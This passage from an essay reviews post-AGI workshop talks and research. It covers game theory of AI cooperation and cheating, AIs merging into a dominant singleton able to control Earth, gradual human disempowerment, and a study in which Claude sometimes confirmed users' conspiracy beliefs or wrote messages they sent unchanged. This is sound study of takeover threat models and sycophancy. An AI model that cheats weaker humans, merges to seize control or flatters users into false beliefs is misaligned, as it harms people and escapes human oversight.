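If the weaker AI can't punish the strong one at all, the strong AI gets 5 in every round and never has a reason to stop cheating. Millidge argues that AIs will cooperate more because they live longer and remember more. Longer lives raise p, but if the strong side still gets 3 or more after cheating, it has no reason to cooperate even if the two are certain to keep meeting.

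Millidge distinguishes an AI that is more powerful than any other from one that is more powerful than all the others combined. The others can still unite against the first kind, so polytheism doesn't require every AI to be equally powerful. But they have to want to unite, and if an AI cheats only people, the other AIs may have no reason to act against it.

Millidge recommends "forgiving tit-for-tat" as the optimal strategy for repeated games. In the transcript, the strategy opens by not cooperating, but this must be a slip. Standard tit-for-tat opens by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who opened by cheating and then copied each other would keep cheating. The forgiving version sometimes overlooks a cheat, so that one mistake doesn't set off endless retaliation.

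It also isn't the best strategy against every player. The best reply to a player who always cheats is to cheat too, and two players who always cheat are stuck in a bad equilibrium however long the game lasts. Repetition makes cooperation possible, but agents may still fail to reach it.

### Could the AIs merge into one?

AIs might also cooperate much more than people do. Millidge asks why the ancient Egyptians never conquered the world, since each conquest should have provided the resources for the next. A pharaoh had to rely on a general, who might decide to become pharaoh, and then on officials, who might keep the taxes. An AI could instead send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge compares the result to the point in evolution when single cells began forming animals, and imagines AIs joining together into "super-minds".

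If joining the largest super-mind is advantageous, everyone might eventually join, leaving a single dominant AI (a singleton) instead of many. Millidge thinks this is very possible. A singleton becomes more likely over a long period because a world of many AIs can turn into one, but a singleton has no rivals that could break it up.

A commenter objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Millidge linked to the monotheist story, had studied how several very capable AIs could make deals with each other. Even without fully merging, such AIs might coordinate so well that people would experience them as one agent, much as a wild animal that strays into human territory experiences us.

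A super-mind could only get so large. No signal travels faster than light, so a mind made of machinery surrounding the sun would take minutes to pass a thought from one side to the other. A colony in another star system would be years away and would need to act alone, so the super-mind would have to align its own successors. Parts of the super-mind might also start reproducing for their own benefit, which Millidge calls "mind cancer". Or minds might join for a while and then separate, as the cells of slime moulds do. These limits would matter a great deal to a civilisation spread across the stars, but the limits set by distance wouldn't stop an AI from controlling the whole Earth.

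Millidge hopes that a singleton formed by merging would have better values than one that won by beating its rivals. Minds that don't care about paperclips won't join a paperclip-making super-mind, so a mind that grows by merging would have to offer something with wide appeal. Millidge's example is liberalism, which let people with different beliefs work together, and Millidge notes that liberal societies outcompeted most others in the 18th and 19th centuries. Carlsmith warned in the longer July talk that a short stretch of human history is weak evidence of which of all possible political systems is most competitive.

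A commenter pointed out that a merger doesn't need shared values. An AI that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could join an AI that wants paperclips, and the merged mind would care 1% about staples and 99% about paperclips. Both could be better off than if they had fought. This kind of merger is probably more realistic, but it is bad news for people, because each party gets a say in proportion to its power, and people who have lost their economic and military importance would have very little.

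### Whether the cooperation would include us

Several commenters on the transcript accepted that AIs might cooperate but doubted that this would preserve anything worth calling human values. One distinguished caring about a friend for the friend's own sake from acting like a friend because it is useful. Millidge had described values as shortcuts that save agents from calculating when to cheat, and worried that a very capable AI would no longer need them. The commenter replied that ordinary people often drop habits that stop being useful. As a child, for example, the commenter asked to be driven everywhere, and gave this up soon after it stopped working. By this argument, if an AI's kindness is a habit like that, even an AI short of superintelligence will drop it once it stops being useful.

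A partial answer is that evolution rewarded friendship only for its results, yet produced creatures that really do love their friends. If AIs can read one another's minds, genuine loyalty could be even more valuable, because a partner could see whether an AI was secretly waiting for a chance to cheat. But AIs might get the same security from a commitment they can't break, without any affection. Another commenter made a similar point about human drives in general, saying that evolution might have found different ways to make a social, tool-using animal, with instincts as unlike ours as a crab's leg is unlike a mouse's.

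Even genuine affection among AIs might not extend to people. A commenter compared AI coalitions to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements but don't matter for their own sake, and said a world containing only corporations would be dead. An AI society might include no people, and its machines might feel nothing. Another commenter asked whether competition had produced goodness only among humans of similar power, and pointed to what humans have done to other species.

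This last objection is the most damaging, because it follows from Millidge's own conditions. All six could hold among AIs while most of them fail between AIs and people. AIs could have similar power to one another, trade with one another and remember who cheated, while people are too weak to punish them and have little to sell. Similarly, humans cooperate with each other on an enormous scale, but this doesn't benefit chickens.

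When a commenter argued that no natural force reliably produces goodness, Millidge mostly agreed, saying that competition can produce it, and did in human evolution, but not "systematically or always". Millidge also conceded that cooperation among AIs might not involve humans or resemble the values we think of as good.

The keynote still seriously weakens Alexander's argument, because competition produced humans and so doesn't have to reduce everything to identical growth-seekers. But competition made people kind mainly to those they needed or had reason to fear, and in a world with AGI, perhaps no AI will need or fear people.

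Millidge described his suggestions for helping human values survive as preliminary. One is to connect human brains directly to computers so that people can keep up with AI society, which would help only if the connected people contributed something the AIs couldn't do without them. The more promising suggestion is to align as many AIs as possible, even if their makers give them somewhat different values, so that they band together against any that turn out badly. These AIs would then protect people, who wouldn't need to be strong themselves.

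That plan depends on the aligned AIs staying loyal and competitive. They would probably have to act against locusts early, while they were still stronger, and keep watching for new ones. AIs would then be doing the policing that Carlsmith found frightening.

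## Did anyone offer a plan for keeping people in charge?

After the Vancouver workshop in July 2025, Duvenaud concluded that nobody had proposed an especially plausible path on which people's interests would still count after AGI. In *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Duvenaud added that people weren't obviously doomed, but that the best plan still seemed to be to "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". To improve on that, the later proposals have to explain who would do what, and why governments, firms and AIs would keep respecting people they no longer needed.

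Duvenaud explained the worry about property rights in an interview with Rob Wiblin that August. English aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, but most of the wealth it created went to other people. Duvenaud said the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer while the country became much richer. People who own a machine economy they don't understand might lose out in the same way. But the aristocrats did not lose everything, and Duvenaud conceded that people might go on collecting a small share of the wealth forever. Duvenaud puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80%.

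### States that no longer need their citizens

In the same interview, Duvenaud argued that after AGI, governments might stop needing their citizens and have more reason to fear them. States can tolerate protest today partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30 or 40% of people had nothing but free time, and could raise their incomes only by demanding more from the state, Duvenaud thinks a government that allowed today's level of civil disobedience would collapse. Even a party that won power by promising to protect people might end up restricting their freedom.

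This assumes that repression would be easier than generosity. A government that could tax an enormously productive economy could buy a lot of contentment with a small part of the proceeds. Qatar, which lives mainly off its gas and oil, gives its citizens generous benefits. That is a much better outcome than the one Duvenaud fears, though Qatar's citizens have little political power.

Competition from rival states could also push governments to treat people worse, as MacInnes argued in July. In a six-minute reply, Patell said that two competing states can avoid this. The Schwartz Reisman Institute describes the two-state case as one example of when this works, so there may be others.

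The number of states matters partly because any one of them could start a race. Suppose each state has a 5% chance per decade of getting a government that will sacrifice its citizens' welfare for an advantage, and that the other states then have to follow. Two states have a 90% chance of getting through a decade without this happening, ten have a 60% chance, and fifty have an 8% chance. Two states have a 36% chance of avoiding it for a century. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from Patell's model. The chances of avoiding a race would be higher if the other states could band together and force the offender to back down.

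Patell's equilibrium doesn't solve Duvenaud's problem either, because a government can fear its own unemployed citizens even if it has no foreign rivals. Another reason is that the equilibrium protects welfare, which people could have without any say in how their state is run.

### Smaller proposals from Vancouver

Other July speakers had ideas that could form part of a plan. Richard Ngo expected future beings to differ hugely in intelligence and power, and suggested aiming for relationships like those between parents and children. Parents usually look after children who can't pay or threaten them, so a relationship like this would meet Duvenaud's test if AIs felt the same way about people. According to Schaeffer's notes, when an audience member asked how to get that love and care started, Ngo said there was lots of work to do.

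Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the AI research organisation Transluce, proposed flooding the internet with examples of AIs acting on good values, so that future models would learn from them. The reverse happened with Bing's "Sydney", whose bad behaviour got into other models' training data. The proposal is unusually concrete, and somebody could start on it now, but it might give a lot of influence to whoever wrote the examples. Tianyi Qiu of Peking University presented research on how particular beliefs can become locked in when AI output changes what people write and believe, which then affects later AI output.

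Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation wanted to upgrade democratic institutions, for example by giving people AI delegates to represent them. A delegate could follow thousands of decisions that its owner has no time to read about. One objection to relying on delegates, raised in Duvenaud's interview with Wiblin, is that governments probably won't let citizens have AIs good enough to organise an effective protest or a coup, and will keep the most capable models for themselves.

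Fazl Barez of Oxford listed four features that make AI politically dangerous. It can take in huge amounts of data, reach decisions nobody can explain, act without human involvement, and work too fast for democratic oversight. A parliament could pass laws against some of these uses today, while it still has the power to enforce them. But a rival state might gain an advantage by allowing those uses, which is MacInnes's argument again.

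### Power and culture in San Diego

The December programme gave more time to these questions, but there is much less evidence of what the speakers argued. In a comment under *The Economics of Transformative AI*, an organiser said they planned to post the remaining talks over the next few weeks. No recording or transcript has turned up for Iason Gabriel, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Deger Turan or Ivan Vendrov, so the main evidence of what they argued is their talk titles in *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*. Turan's title, "Concrete Mechanisms for Slow Loss of Control", fits *Gradual Disempowerment*, which Turan co-wrote, and suggests the talk was more about the problem than its solution.

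*Full-stack alignment* (2025) is probably the closest published argument to Gabriel's talk on resisting disempowerment and Kasirzadeh's on human power. Joe Edelman wrote it with many others, including Gabriel, Kasirzadeh, Vendrov and Duvenaud. Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute had already presented this work in Vancouver. Its main idea is that people should align AI systems together with the institutions that build and use them. If a company makes money by keeping people hooked, an AI that faithfully serves the company will make the problem worse.

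The paper also calls for "thick models of value", meaning richer descriptions of what people care about than a written list of instructions or a ranking of the answers they prefer. A ranking might record that someone chose gambling over a walk, but not that the person wishes they had gone for the walk. This is a sensible goal for AI, but it doesn't explain why a company or government would adopt a better model of people's values if a worse one were more profitable.

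Vendrov's talk was titled "Supercooperation as an alternative to Superintelligence". A Seoul workshop on AI and democracy in July 2026 was also named "Supercooperation", though no public source connects it to his talk. The main example in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* takeaways (2026) is Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that turns citizens' conversations with AI into law. This is a working case of AI giving people more influence, but it relies on an elected party, so it still needs a state in which elections matter.

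Anders Sandberg's separate talk, *Law, Liberty and Leviathan*, helps explain his title "Cyborg Leviathans and Human Niche Construction". He starts with the fact that people have limited mental abilities and find it hard to coordinate. Institutions such as queues and markets help. A queue settles who goes first without anyone having to judge who deserves it. Sandberg sees such institutions as tools that extend human thinking, and argues that software can extend it too.

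Until now, these institutions have relied on people making their own decisions. AI could change this by making deals easier to negotiate, changing the advantages of size, and doing mental work that only people could do before. Society might then coordinate much better but no longer need human autonomy to produce wealth. Sandberg asks whether we can have better coordination and still keep a liveable niche for humanity.

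Obedient AIs wouldn't be enough to protect that niche. Even if every shopper had an AI that followed instructions perfectly, prices would still come from AIs bargaining with each other, and the shoppers might not understand the result or be able to change it. Keeping a niche is also a more modest goal than staying in charge, since animals in a nature reserve have a niche but don't set its boundaries.

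### What people hand over to chatbots

The best data on any of this comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), published the month after the workshop. The study analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic during the study, and two of the workshop's organisers, Douglas and Duvenaud, supervised it.

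The study is about "situational disempowerment", which happens when people's beliefs become less accurate, their judgements stop reflecting their own values, or they act against those values. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as ordinary coding help. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each form of disempowerment. The ratings measure the potential for disempowerment because researchers usually can't tell what someone values from a single conversation. The larger model also checked for signs that disempowerment had happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. The approximate rates below come from the paper and Anthropic's summary of it.

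| What could go wrong | Mild potential | Moderate | Severe | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Handing over moral judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None detected |
| Handing over personal decisions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

In the worst cases, Claude confirmed people's beliefs about elaborate plots against them, or wrote dozens of romantic messages that they seem to have sent unchanged. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the highest rate of moderate or severe potential for problems, at about 8%, compared with less than 1% for software development.

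These rates are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would meet it except when the human answered "severe". The count of actual harm is probably too low, since people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

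Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Approval was below average when there were signs that people had acted against their values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. This supports the complaint in *Full-stack alignment* about learning values from people's preferences. An AI company that trained only on thumbs-up ratings could reward behaviour that undermines its users.

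Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, software that predicts which answers people will like and is used to help train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the average answer. So ordinary training may not make the problem much worse, but developers can't rely on it for a fix.

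In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The cause is unclear. Claude may have changed, or people may have become more willing to discuss personal problems with it. As models improved, users may also have sent fewer complaints about simple mistakes, leaving a larger share of personal conversations in the sample.

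The study says much less about whether people are losing power over society. Sharma and colleagues suggest that teams of people and AIs may outcompete people working alone, and that if the people in those teams defer too much to the AI, more and more of the economy and culture could stop reflecting human values. But they didn't measure this, and they accept that gradual disempowerment could happen without the kind they studied. For example, someone could have accurate beliefs and sound values, never ask a chatbot for advice, and still have no job and no political influence.

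Anthropic notes that people usually gave up control by asking Claude what to do and being told, not because Claude pushed them. Making AI more obedient wouldn't prevent this, so even a plan that starts from controllable AI needs some way to stop people from handing over decisions they would later want back.

### What participants made of it

Raymond Douglas wrote a week after the San Diego meeting that nobody had good answers about how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but felt that, compared with July, people were beginning to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Another attendee recalled fairly little specific, technical discussion of economics and politics after AGI, with the obvious exception of Korinek's talk. The attendee thought this was mainly because it is nobody's job to think about these subjects.

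Douglas found a disagreement about the difficulty of alignment especially productive. Some participants thought alignment was easy and wanted to start solving the other problems. Others thought it was hard and hoped that discussing the aftermath of AGI would persuade people to stop building it. Both groups had reasons to attend a workshop that assumed alignment would succeed, but they would want very different plans from it.

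Douglas also noticed that people mostly became less worried when they saw others working on the problem, and more worried when they thought about it themselves. If so, the meeting may have made the situation look more under control than it was, which is the effect Duvenaud feared after Vancouver. One reader argued that there was little need for a detailed plan because an aligned superintelligence would take care of everything under a "benevolent sovereign". This is the "ask AI what to do" half of Duvenaud's plan, and it would leave the sovereign in charge.

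### Berkeley, May 2026

The organisers announced a third workshop for 23 and 24 May 2026 at Lighthaven in Berkeley. The call has the same title as the one for Vancouver, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, and its themes were political economy, the role of AI, and cultural and moral change. The organisers asked how political systems could adapt when they no longer need people, and whether any equilibrium would preserve human values that don't help anyone compete. They also paid more attention to the AIs, asking how they would think about themselves and what would happen if they became independent economic actors.

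The call lists "speakers so far", so it shows what the organisers planned, not what people said. Two of the titles relate directly to the earlier meetings. Paul Christiano was to describe "A typical, reasonably-good future", which sounds like the plausible path that Duvenaud had been missing. David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, was to speak on "The Mechanics of Pausing AGI". His talk would give the participants who wanted to halt AGI a practical question to work on, whereas the December programme had assumed that transformative AI would eventually arrive.

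Three talks were about states: Samuel Hammond on "Post-AGI Statecraft", Sean Lavelle on "AGI and Military Strategic Instability" and Anton Leicht on "The Permanent Periphery". Judging by its title, Leicht's was about countries that AGI leaves behind, which the two-state version of Patell's argument doesn't cover. David Dalrymple's "The Flourishing Coalition" brings to mind Millidge's hope that well-aligned AIs will band together. Michael Muthukrishna was to discuss cultural evolution, and Andrew Critch "Schelling Goodness". A Schelling point is a choice that people converge on without talking to each other, such as meeting under the station clock, so Critch may have been asking whether very different minds would reach similar ideas of what is good.

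Seb Krier's title, "Coasian Bargaining at Scale", refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people can often settle conflicts through deals if bargaining is cheap and rights are clear. Suppose noise from a data centre does $50,000 of harm a year to its neighbours, and quieter equipment would cost $20,000 a year. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the company will buy the equipment. If the company has a right to make noise, the neighbours can pay it $30,000 a year to use the quieter equipment, and both sides gain. Today, organising the neighbours might cost more than the deal is worth, but their AIs could negotiate it for almost nothing. That would give ordinary people a new way to protect their interests, as long as they still had enforceable rights or money to bargain with.
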